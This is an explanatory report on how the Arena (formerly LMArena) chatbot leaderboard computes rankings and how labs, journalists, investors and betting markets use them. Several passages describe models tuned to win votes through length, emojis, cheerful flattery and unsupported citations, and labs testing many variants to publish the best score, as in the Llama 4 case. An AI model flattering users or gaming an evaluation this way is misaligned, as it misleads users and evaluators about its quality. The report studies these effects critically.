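# How the LMArena leaderboard shapes AI lab marketing and the story of an AI race

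## How the Arena turns votes into a ranking

The Arena is a website that ranks AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by popular vote. A visitor types a question or an instruction, two unnamed models answer it side by side, and the visitor picks the better answer. The company behind the site uses millions of these votes to calculate a score for each model, and publishes the scores on leaderboards. Images, video and web development have their own leaderboards. The best known leaderboard is the Text Arena, which covers general chat, and a report that a model "tops the Arena" usually refers to this one.

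The site began as Chatbot Arena, a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, and its makers published their first leaderboard in May 2023 (LMArena, 2025). It was at first one of several projects at LMSYS, a research collective, and moved to its own web address in September 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). McKay's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company* reports that the Berkeley researchers formed a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., in April 2025 and that it did business as LMArena. On 28 January 2026 the company shortened its name to Arena. At the time, it counted more than 5 million monthly users. The company sells evaluations to businesses, including the AI labs whose models it ranks.

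### One battle

Each comparison is a "battle". The user types a prompt and reads two anonymous answers, and the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) explains. A user who cannot choose may call a tie or reject both answers. Users can also chat with models they pick by name, but Arena's *FAQ* rules out votes cast with the names showing.

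Arena draws the two models at random. Under the policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), public models typically have an equal chance of appearing, but adjustments can favour new and leading models. At least one of the two must be publicly available. The other may be an unreleased model under a codename. Labs test private variants this way before a launch.

If the user carries on after voting, the site draws two new models and gives both the winning answer as part of the conversation so far. About 30% of votes in the mid-2025 data that LMArena (2025) analysed came from these later rounds. These votes count towards the scores and shift them a little. Google's Gemini models did worse in later rounds, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better. A model's score therefore depends partly on how the site arranges conversations.

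Since March 2026 the Arena has turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles, and in May it began counting those votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), voters in these battles tended to favour the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when the earlier replies in the chat came from the same company's models. The Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores.

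The Arena excludes some votes from the calculation. It removes some votes on very common prompts, and when it tightened this filter in July 2025, the change removed around 10% of votes. It also discards conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its name (under 4% of votes), and since September 2025 it has excluded votes from users whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

### From votes to scores

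The Arena score is a number chosen so that the difference between two models' scores predicts how often one beats the other. For models with scores A and B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one, or about 91%.

Labs and journalists often call this number an "Elo", after the chess rating system, which has a similar scale but a different calculation. Chess Elo adjusts two players' ratings after each game, so the result depends on the order of play. Chatbot Arena switched to the Bradley–Terry model in December 2023, according to the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025). This method uses all the battles at once to find the set of scores that makes the whole record of wins and losses most probable. Two AI models that have never been matched against each other still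 get comparable scores, because they have opponents in common.

In practice this is a logistic regression, a standard way of predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Each battle becomes a row of data containing the result, along with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and zero for all the others. The regression estimates a strength for each model.

Only differences between scores are meaningful, since adding 100 points to every model's score would change no predictions. To keep the scale steady over time, LMArena fixed the score of one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 and measured the others relative to it. A score of 1527 therefore means nothing by itself, and scores from different leaderboards cannot be compared. For example, in the week when 1527 was the top score in the Text Arena, the top score in web development was 1824.

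The formula shows how small the gaps at the top are. The examples come from the Text Arena for 16–22 November 2026, as reported in *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

- Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, in first place, led Gemini 4 Argon, in second, by 7 points. The exponent is −7/400, 10 to that power is about 0.96, and 1/1.96 gives a win rate of 51%.
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, in fifth place, led Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, in 22nd, by 18 points. That works out at 53%.
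- Gemini 4 Carbon led Kimi K3 by 39 points, or 56%.

These percentages ignore ties, which the basic Bradley–Terry model doesn't account for. If a third of votes are ties, a 7-point lead means about 34 wins, 33 losses and 33 ties in 100 battles. A user who tried both models for an afternoon would not be able to notice the difference. Even with a 39-point lead, the lower-rated model still wins 44 of every 100 battles that don't end in a tie.

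Uneven numbers of votes are a harder problem. In the Michigan researchers' comparison of rating systems, Bradley–Terry was accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons. Otherwise, a new model could look stronger than it was, and new models tend to get the headlines. To keep heavily sampled models from dominating the fit, the Arena gives a battle less weight the more often battles of its kind appear, a method introduced in its current form in July 2025. Reweighting doesn't make up for a new model's lack of votes, and the Arena acknowledges that it makes the scores less precise.

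### From scores to ranks

Each score comes with a confidence interval, printed as ± points, which shows the range where the score plausibly lies given the votes so far. LMArena's released code for computing its leaderboards uses 95% intervals in its worked example. More votes narrow the interval, but halving it takes roughly four times as many. A model can enter the table with as few as 1,000 votes. In the November table, Gemini 4 Carbon had 4,262 votes and an interval of ±10, while the much older Claude Opus 4.6 had 84,188 votes and an interval of ±3.

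The current rule for turning scores into ranks dates from 14 November 2025. The Arena publishes a "raw rank" and a "rank spread" for each model. The raw rank is the model's place in the order of scores, with no ties. The rank spread is the range of places the model could hold, given the intervals around the scores. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals have an upper end above the lower end of its own. Two models count as tied if their rank spreads overlap.

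Applied to the top five in November, the rule gives this:

| Raw rank | Model | Maker | Score | Interval | Best possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1527 ±10 | 1517–1537 | 1 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 1520 ±5 | 1515–1525 | 1 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 1513 ±9 | 1504–1522 | 1 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | Meta | 1511 ±6 | 1505–1517 | 1 or 2 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1506 ±6 | 1500–1512 | 3 |

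The intervals of the three Gemini models overlap, so the rule cannot separate them, and any of the three could be the true leader. The upper end of Muse Wonder's interval and the lower end of Carbon's both round to 1517, so whether Muse Wonder could be first depends on a fraction of a point. Claude Opus 5.5 cannot be first, because its entire interval is below those of Carbon and Argon.

Comparing intervals like this is a cautious test, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the scores is larger than chance would easily explain. If the errors in two scores are independent, the margin on their difference is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. For Carbon and Argon, that margin is about ±11 and the gap is 7, so the two are indistinguishable. For Carbon and Neon, it is about ±13.5 and the gap is 14, which is too close to support a conclusion.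 Muse Wonder's 16-point deficit would pass this looser test. The votes indicate that a Google model probably led, but not which one.

The 2025 rule also changed how the leaderboard shows ties. In LMSYS's 2024 tables, several models could share a rank, and at one point at least five shared sixth place. Now exactly one model holds rank 1, and a separate column shows the uncertainty. Quoting the rank without that column can make a statistical tie look like a win.

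### What a vote measures

Confidence intervals account only for chance in which votes came in, not for whether voters reward the right things. Collecting more votes would not remove a bias that all voters share.

The method has strengths. Blind comparison keeps brand loyalty out of the vote, at least for users who cannot recognise a model by its manner. Most AI tests are fixed lists of questions with known answers, and developers can end up training a model on them, deliberately or not. The Arena has no answer key to memorise, and its questions keep changing. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* examined 355,575 battles from May to December 2024 and found that about 75% of each day's prompts were unlike anything submitted on an earlier day, and that fewer than 1% appeared in popular benchmarks. LMArena adds that its voters are unpaid and judge answers to their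 own questions, so they have some reason to care about the result.

However, fresh prompts don't protect against a developer who learns what voters like, because voters' tastes are much more predictable than the wording of future prompts.

Those voters are also self-selected. LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) counted 316,372 of them up to spring 2024, with a median of one vote each and a maximum of 591. Slightly more than half of the conversations in the mid-2025 data were in English. The group is large and varied, but nobody chose it to represent the public or the professionals who pay for AI models. Users can also vote without checking the answers, so someone who asks about a disease or a tax rule may well prefer the answer that reads better and never learn that it was wrong.

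Length is the best-documented influence on votes. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced "style control", which corrects for the length of answers and their use of headers, bold text and lists. It adds these features to the regression as if they were extra competitors. The length feature is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, so 20 words against 40 counts for far more than 500 against 520. The regression estimates how much a longer answer helps whichever model gives it, and each model's score then leaves out that effect.

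Length had a coefficient of 0.249, about eight times that of lists, the next largest. If one unit is one standard deviation, as is usual for normalised features, an answer that much longer than its rival would win about 56% of votes between otherwise equal models, roughly the share expected from a 39-point lead.

The correction changed some models' rankings considerably. Grok-2 mini, a small model from Elon Musk's company xAI, fell from 6th to 18th, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top two models kept their places. The shifts were similarly large on difficult prompts, where Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th and GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th.

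Style control started as an option and became the default within a year. By 26 August 2025, the Arena had made an exception for its search leaderboard, returning it to uncorrected scores while it studied how style worked there. The rules of Accrue's betting market for that September, *Will Company I have the top AI model on September 30?*, describe the Text Arena's default as "style control on". Older and newer ranks therefore use different definitions of the score, and a model's rise or fall between them may be due entirely to the change in scoring.

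LMSYS acknowledged that the correction is limited because it relies on observation rather than experiment. Good answers are sometimes long because they explain their reasoning, and the regression cannot cleanly separate useful explanation from padding. It may therefore penalise some models for being thorough, or still partly reward padding.

Tone also matters. In April 2025 the Arena sorted answers by how cheerful they were, which is about the closest it has come to measuring flattery. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the win rate the formula gives for a 100-point lead. This may be partly because better models were also more cheerful. Still, when the researchers controlled for emoji and sentiment along with style, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in rank, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

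Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected around 12,000 votes on models that search the web and found that users also preferred answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not support the claims. The Arena can correct for a preference like this once someone has identified and measured it. But the style-control data that LMArena released in July 2025 contained only length and formatting counts, so a cheerful tone probably still earned models points after style control became the default.

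## How AI labs use Arena ranks in launch announcements

A lab can advertise a model's Arena rank on launch day because it has already tested the model on the site under a codename. The Arena shares the score with the lab privately, and if the lab launches the model, they can announce the rank together.

One of these tests became public by accident. On 29 April 2024, an undocumented model called gpt2-chatbot appeared on the site. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, thought some of its answers were better than GPT-4 Turbo's and guessed it was a preview from OpenAI. About a week later, an error message confirmed this. OpenAI launched the model as GPT-4o on 13 May.

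By the following spring, labs had moved the rank to the top of some launch posts. Kavukcuoglu (2025) wrote in the opening paragraph of *Gemini 2.5* that Google's new model "debuts at #1 on LMArena by a significant margin".

### Two first places in two days

When xAI launched Grok 4.1 on 17 November 2025, the first public benchmark in its announcement, *Grok 4.1* (2025), was the Text Arena. A reasoning version of the model, codenamed quasarflux, ranked first with a score of 1483, and a faster version, codenamed tensor, ranked second with 1465. xAI called the reasoning version's 31-point lead over the best model from any other company "a commanding margin", which means it would win about 54% of battles against that model.

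The improvement over xAI's earlier models was much larger, since Grok 4 had ranked 33rd. In xAI's blind tests, users preferred Grok 4.1 to its predecessor 64.78% of the time, which corresponds to about 106 points on the Arena's scale. xAI said it achieved this by using other AI models as judges to train Grok's "style, personality, helpfulness, and alignment". Arena voters reward much the same qualities, so the jump from 33rd to first is good evidence that people liked talking to Grok 4.1, but weaker evidence that it had become better at difficult work.

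Google launched Gemini 3 the next day. In the launch post, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai (2025) listed an Arena score of 1501 before the other benchmark results, which included tests of expert knowledge and mathematics. They also claimed first place in web development, and Pichai mentioned in his introduction that Gemini 2.5 Pro had topped the Arena for more than six months.

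VentureBeat reported that Gemini 3 Pro's score of 1501 was preliminary and came from votes cast before the release, but Google's post didn't mention this. The score put Gemini 3 Pro 17 points ahead of Grok 4.1, which corresponds to a win rate of about 52% against it. Gemini 3 Pro was also the first model to pass 1500, though 1500 has no special meaning on the Arena's scale.

Other labs gave the Arena less space. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in March 2025, its short announcement listed better instruction-following and fewer emojis but didn't mention an Arena rank. Willison noted that the model had just reached second place, and took this as a sign that the update mattered. Anthropic led its Claude 4 announcement in May with coding, and OpenAI led its GPT-5 announcement in August with tests of mathematics, coding, image understanding and health. Moonshot did cite the Arena in its July technical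 report on Kimi K2, which ranked first among open-weight models and fifth overall.

### Llama 4

The best-known dispute over an advertised score began on 5 April 2025, when Meta launched its open-weight Llama 4 models. The opening summary of Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) claimed that Llama 4 Maverick had the best ratio of performance to cost in its class, and cited an "experimental chat version" that had scored 1417 on the Arena. That score put the chat version second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

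Meta did not offer the experimental version for download. Users soon noticed that the downloadable Maverick lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the Arena version. In *Llama 4*, published in his AI newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert called Meta's wording "sneaky" and pointed out that the company's flagship result came from a model it had not released.

On 8 April the Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the model's answers in these battles were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emojis. With style control, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. The Arena then tested the downloadable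 version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

Meta had disclosed that the score came from an experimental version, but not how that version differed. Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that Meta had trained on test questions and blamed reports of uneven quality on services that were still setting up the models. Neither point explains why Meta advertised the score of a model its customers could not download.

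Maverick's fall from 2nd to 32nd probably makes the difference in quality between its two versions look larger than it was. The Decoder noted that the gaps between models were often marginal, and that the leaderboard placed the older Qwen 2.5 above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But a thirty-place difference suggests that tuning a model for voters can greatly change its rank.

### Testing many versions and publishing the best

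Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that private testing let a few labs inflate their scores. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the Arena, and others were at universities including Princeton and Stanford. They combined data on 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 model makers from January 2024 to April 2025.

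"The Leaderboard Illusion" looked for private variants by collecting about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and recording how the models identified themselves. It counted 27 from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and 10 from Google. Another 16 on the vision leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. The startup Reka had one, and academic labs had none.

Testing many variants inflates the highest score even if no variant is better than the others. If a lab tests 27 equally good versions of a model, chance in the votes will still give them different scores. If those scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest will on average be about 20 points too high, because the largest of 27 draws is expected to be about two standard deviations above the mean. With ten versions the excess is about 15 points, and with two it is about 6.

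A standard deviation of 10 points is realistic for a short test. Gemini 4 Carbon's interval of ±10 in November 2026 implies a standard deviation of about 5 points after 4,262 votes, and a quarter as many votes would double that to about 10. Only 21 points separated first place from fifth that month, so 20 points is a lot at the top of the leaderboard.

This excess shrinks as new votes come in. If a lab picks the top-scoring version after 1,000 votes per version, and that version then receives 9,000 more, an excess of 20 points shrinks to about 2. But the lab announces the score on launch day, when the excess is largest.

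Singh and colleagues estimated much larger effects from a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. A summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objected that the size of the effect depended on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as fresh votes arrive. The calculation above gives about 14 points for the same case, so LMArena's figure looks reasonable, but 11 points would still have been enough to lift the second-placed model above the first in November 2026.

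The researchers also tried this on the real Arena. They submitted the same Cohere model twice without telling the organisers, and the two copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped and that the difference was ordinary noise. The difference was noise, but a lab that can publish only the higher of two scores still benefits from it. In a second trial, two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

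When a lab privately tests versions that differ in quality, the highest scorer tends to be the better model, at least by voters' standards. LMArena sees private testing as beneficial because it gives labs early feedback and helps them release the version that people prefer.

The two sides also disagreed about who knew that labs could do this. Singh and colleagues called it an unstated policy for a few preferred companies. They cited the November 2024 rankings as further evidence that these companies had several versions ready. A Gemini model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and a newer Gemini model took the lead on the 21st.

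LMArena answered that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that any lab could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Willison had noted the policy during the gpt2-chatbot episode, so codenamed testing was already publicly known. But LMArena also promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that every lab could test multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier version had not made this clear.

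### Who gets the voting data

Private variants also bring in data, because a lab that runs its own models can collect every prompt they receive in battles. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models from many makers together received 29.7%. At the peak, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of a day's battles, compared with a peak of 3.3% for Reka.

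LMArena said it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that the largest labs often had several of these models. It also put the share of open models at 40.9% and accused the researchers of leaving out open-weight models such as Llama. The disagreement over open models is mostly about labels, because the paper counts fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%, and adding them to the open-weight share gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

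To see how much the data helped, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model on datasets of equal size, containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. They used GPT-4o to compare each model's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
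| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while results on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. The researchers concluded that the models had learned to do well on Arena-style prompts without becoming more capable in general. They also found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025.

LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result does not show a 112% gain on the Arena itself. The researchers defended the test by citing a 98.6% correlation between its rankings and the Arena's. But a test can rank existing models correctly and still exaggerate the gain from training on similar prompts. The experiment also started from a small model with no Arena data. Google's Gemini app had more than 650 million monthly users by November 2025, and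 a company with that many users probably gains less from Arena chats because it has so many of its own. The experiment makes it plausible that Arena data helps, but it doesn't reliably estimate how much it helps a large lab.

Singh and colleagues also found that the Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models in battles, although its official list of retired models had only 47 names. This affected 87.8% of open-weight models and 80% of closed ones. A retired model keeps its score from old battles while users' questions change. In the researchers' simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the final order. LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

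### What the Arena changed

LMArena also promised to label a model's score "provisional" if the lab had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The label would stay until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes.

The Llama 4 case led to stricter rules about which model a score belongs to. Under the policy that Arena updated in April 2026, a lab that wants a score before public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. It must also announce the early access publicly and release the model within two weeks of the score. If the released model differs from the tested one, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until Arena can test the released model. Another version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also requires the lab to keep the model available to Arena for at least 30 days.

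These rules would have prevented Meta from advertising a score of 1417 for a model it did not release, but they still allow selection. A lab could test 27 versions, release the one that scored highest and truthfully confirm that the released model is the one it tested. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every private score and limiting each lab to a small number of variants, such as three at a time, but LMArena did not promise to do either in its reply.

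Scores from autumn 2026 show little sign of large inflation at launch. *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026) gives debut scores of 1509 for Claude Opus 5.5, 1525 for Gemini 4 Argon and 1513 for Muse Wonder. By 22 November, these had fallen by 3, 5 and 2 points respectively. Two older models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6, fell by 3 and 2 points between early September and late November, according to 凤凰网, so most of the decline may be general drift. The debut scores might already have included some votes cast after launch, which would hide part of any inflation.

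### Launches in late 2026

By the second half of 2026, labs were leading their announcements with results other than Arena ranks. Fortune (2026) reported that when Meta launched Muse Spark 1.1 in July, it promoted the model's coding and reasoning, and Mark Zuckerberg emphasised "strong agentic and multimodal models at very low cost". ("Agentic" models carry out multi-step tasks with software tools.) The model was sixth in the Text Arena, behind five Claude models, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*.

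In September, after Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, posted "gemini who?" on X. Fortune reported that the model had just overtaken all of Google's models on the Intelligence Index, in which the testing company Artificial Analysis combines results from several benchmarks.

Google's Gemini 4 launches are the clearest sign of the change, because Google had an Arena rank worth advertising. On 30 September, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) introduced the model as one for coding, business tasks and cyber defence. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave the model's Intelligence Index score the same day, before the public could use it. The model also entered the Text Arena in first place. But when Google released it to everyone on 13 October, the ranking that *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) repeated from Google's post was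 first place on the Vals Index, which covers work in finance, coding, law and tax.

Coverage of the next two Gemini models also centred on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) announced that Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in October. Constantin's *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026) reported that Gemini 4 Neon took third place in November, and also gave its speed and price.

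One likely reason for the shift is that the Text Arena no longer separates the leading models well. 凤凰网 reported that only 2 points separated seventh place from tenth in the week of 16–22 November. Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503, the same score as the much older Claude Opus 4.6. But Fable 5.2 led the Arena's leaderboard for agents with a net improvement score of 27.4%, against 19.1% for second place.

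Other new models also did better outside general chat. No OpenAI model was in the Text Arena's top ten that week, but GPT-6.2 Astra entered the web development leaderboard in fifth place and the agent leaderboard in seventh. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max entered the same two leaderboards in ninth and 18th place. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was seven places below the older Kimi K3 in the Text Arena but five places above it in web development. A lab that opened its launch announcement with a Text Arena rank would have had little progress to show for any of these models.

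## How the press, investors and betting markets use the rankings

### From first place to "winning the AI race"

Journalists repeated Gemini 3's Arena score of 1501 within a day of its launch in November 2025. In *Gemini 3 and Antigravity, explained*, published in Fortune, Smith (2025) listed the Arena score first among the model's results and wrote that the model was "topping virtually every other LLM" (large language model). The article did not mention that the lead was small or that the score was preliminary. Fortune disclosed that generative AI had helped with the first draft.

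Other outlets covered the launch as part of a race. The Verge's *'Holy shit': Gemini 3 is winning the AI race* described the Arena as "essentially the Billboard Hot 100 of AI model ranking", a reference to the American chart of popular songs. The full headline ended with "for now", and a Claude model took first place in February 2026. The article also mentioned other benchmarks, the million people who tried the model on its first day, and congratulations from the heads of OpenAI and xAI.

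The Decoder's *Analysts say Google now leads the AI performance race* based its headline on a different measure, Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which put Gemini 3 Pro three points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The article attributed the Arena score to Google and added that Gemini 3 Pro cost more to run than its predecessor and hallucinated, or made things up, more often than competing models. So the claim that Google led didn't depend on the Arena alone, but a reader who saw only "leads" or "winning" would probably imagine a much larger gap than a 52% win rate against Grok 4.1.

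The leaderboard and the Hot 100 both measure popularity, but readers easily take the top AI model to be the most capable, while few people think the top song is the best ever recorded.

People in the field often call the Arena a "vibes" benchmark, meaning that it records how answers feel to users, not whether they are correct. That was part of its appeal to journalists, who could not check whether a lab had trained its model on the questions in a fixed test. The Arena gave them a single number from outside the lab. Its co-founder Anastasios Angelopoulos still made this case in Equity's podcast interview *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry* (2026), where he contrasted fixed tests with the hundreds of thousands of new conversations the Arena receives every day.

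Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI whose posts many developers follow, endorsed the Arena before he came to doubt it. In December 2023 he wrote on X that he trusted only two evaluations of language models, Chatbot Arena and the comments on a Reddit forum. In April 2025, after "The Leaderboard Illusion" came out, he wrote that he had become suspicious of the Arena some time earlier. A Gemini model had ranked first by a wide margin, but when he switched to it for a few days it seemed worse than his usual model. Claude 3.5, which he thought was excellent, ranked low at around the same time. He suspected that some labs were making models that did better on the Arena but were not better overall. This is one user's impression, but he formed it over days of work, while most Arena voters compare two answers and leave.

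### Investors

In April 2026 the Japanese bank MUFG reprinted the Arena's top 40 under the heading "Global AI LM Rankings". MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026) explains that the ranking comes from users' prompts and votes, but gives only ranks, with no scores or confidence intervals. An investor cannot tell from it whether first place is ahead of tenth by 5 points or 100.

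The ranks can also mislead readers about which company is ahead. Four companies held the top ten places, and versions of one model, Grok 4.20, took three of them. The chat version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ranked eighth, but the same model at its "High" setting, which makes it reason for longer before answering, ranked 40th, two places below the much older GPT-4o. GPT-4o would not be the better choice for difficult analysis, despite its higher rank.

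MUFG also compared the top ten models of June 2024, April 2025 and April 2026. Its table ranks "Llama 4 Maverick Experimental", the version that Meta never released, second for April 2025. The table has no note about this or about the dispute over the model's score, which was a year old by then. The 2024 and 2025 rankings probably also leave out style control, which had become the default by 2026.

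It is harder to show that an Arena rank moved a share price than that the press reprinted it, because the rank would have to come out when investors learned nothing else about the company. Launches bring other news too. On the day Google announced Gemini 3's first place, it also released the model, put it into Search and introduced a new coding product. If Alphabet's shares rose that day, the rank could have caused the rise, contributed a small part of it or had no effect.

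Looser comparisons have the same problem. *Prediction markets*, an article by Kubinec in the newsletter The Deep View, reported at the end of 2025 that bettors gave Google a 74% chance of having the best model at the end of March and Alphabet a 36% chance of becoming the world's largest company by the end of 2026. Both figures reflect optimism about Google, but they don't show that either caused the other.

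TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* goes further and describes the Arena as "influencing funding, launches, and PR cycles". Labs' announcements support the claim about launches and publicity. The claim about funding is plausible, especially for a startup with few customers to point to, but much harder to check.

### Betting on first place

Prediction markets use the ranking most directly, because it determines which bets pay out. On sites such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people buy contracts on future events for 1 to 99 cents. A contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 40 cents implies a probability of about 40%.

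A contract on the "best AI model" needs a precise definition of "best", and the definition is a position on the Text Arena. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) sets out the rules for the contracts that end on 31 December 2026:

| Rule | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| What the bettor chooses | A named model | A company |
| Table | Text Arena, style control off | Text Arena, style control off |
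| Time of the check (US Eastern) | 10 a.m. | Noon |
| First column used | "Rank (UB)" | "Rank" |
| If there is a tie | Higher score, then more votes, then earlier release | Higher score, including hidden decimals, then alphabetical order of companies |

The choice of table matters because the Arena's default leaderboard has style control on. A model can rank first on the page most visitors see and still lose a bet settled with style control off. One Polymarket contract for the end of 2025 drew more than 12,000 traders, but its rules, as shown on the trading-data site Struct, didn't name a style setting.

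"UB" stands for upper bound, the best rank a model could hold given its confidence interval. Kalshi's first step therefore accounts for statistical uncertainty, but its second step, which breaks ties by score, ignores it. On 24 November 2026, according to DeFi Rate, Gemini 4 Carbon had a score of 1539 and Gemini 4 Argon had 1528. If their intervals were as wide as in the default table that month (±10 and ±5), they ran from 1529 to 1549 and from 1523 to 1533. These intervals overlap, so either model could be first, and Kalshi would treat them as tied and then choose Carbon for its higher score. A contract on Carbon would pay $1 and a contract on Argon nothing, based on an 11-point gap that corresponds to a win rate of about 52% and could be due to chance in the votes.

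This problem doesn't affect Polymarket here, since both models belong to Google, but it can also arise between companies. Polymarket's November 2025 contract ignored ranks and confidence intervals and used the highest score, according to the rules reproduced in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of November?*. The December 2026 rules count even decimals that the leaderboard doesn't display. A lead of a tenth of a point, which predicts a win rate of 50.01%, would pay in full. The rules break exact ties alphabetically, so Google would beat xAI.

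Betting odds are a poor measure of how much better one model is than another. In late November 2026, Polymarket's prices implied a 97% chance that Google would finish the month in first place. Based on the default table, Google's top model would have won about 53% of battles against Anthropic's best. Bettors can be nearly certain which of two almost equally good models will rank higher if little time remains for the order to change.

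The two sites can also settle their markets differently. In October 2026 Polymarket paid out on Google, while every model listed on Kalshi lost because Kalshi had no contract on the model that finished first. The same thing happened in July and September, when Anthropic won on Polymarket.

### How much people bet, and what the odds predict

Trading grew quickly in 2025. Raab (2025), in *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses*, put the volume across all AI prediction markets at around $20 million that August, including bets on regulation and on OpenAI's ownership. Polymarket's monthly contracts on the best model later grew larger than that on their own, and then shrank:

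| Month | Winner on Polymarket | Polymarket volume | Winning model on Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Google | $7.5 million | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| November 2025 | Google | $7.5 million | Gemini 3 Pro |
| December 2025 | Google | $36.3 million | Gemini 3 Pro |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $22.5 million | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | $22.3 million | Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) |
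| July 2026 | Anthropic | $8.2 million | None of those listed |
| October 2026 | Google | $4.2 million | None of those listed |

DeFi Rate counted only about $1.95 million in betting across the two sites for November 2026 as of the 24th, though a month with a clear favourite would attract less betting anyway. Labs were also giving Arena ranks less space in their launches by then.

Trading volume is a poor guide to how many people hold an opinion. Of the $7.5 million traded on the November 2025 contract, $2.7 million was on whether the French company Mistral would win, more than on Google and OpenAI combined, even though Mistral had almost no chance. Much of this trading probably came from people buying "no" for slightly less than a dollar to collect the dollar later.

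The best-known bet followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025. Foster McCoy, a 27-year-old day trader, noticed that people were misreading a ranking site that seemed to favour the new model. He bet $4,500 that Google's Gemini would be the best AI that month, and Raab reports that he made $10,000 within a few hours. He sold before the contract settled, once other bettors had come round to his view. He made his money by understanding the ranking's rules before they did, and he didn't need to know which model was better.

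A Kalshi spokesman said in PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football* (2025) that the company's prices "serve as a source of truth" on the likelihood of events, "including AI model progress". Some journalists treat them as one. Kubinec's headline was "Google to win 2026 AI race", and besides the 74% for March, he cited a 65% chance that Google would have the best model at the end of June. Anthropic won both months. These two misses don't prove the odds were bad, since a 74% favourite should lose about a quarter of the time. But the headline presented bets on one leaderboard on a few dates as a forecast for the whole industry. Kubinec did warn that the sites advertise heavily to ordinary traders with no inside knowledge, and suggested reading the prices as a measure of public sentiment.

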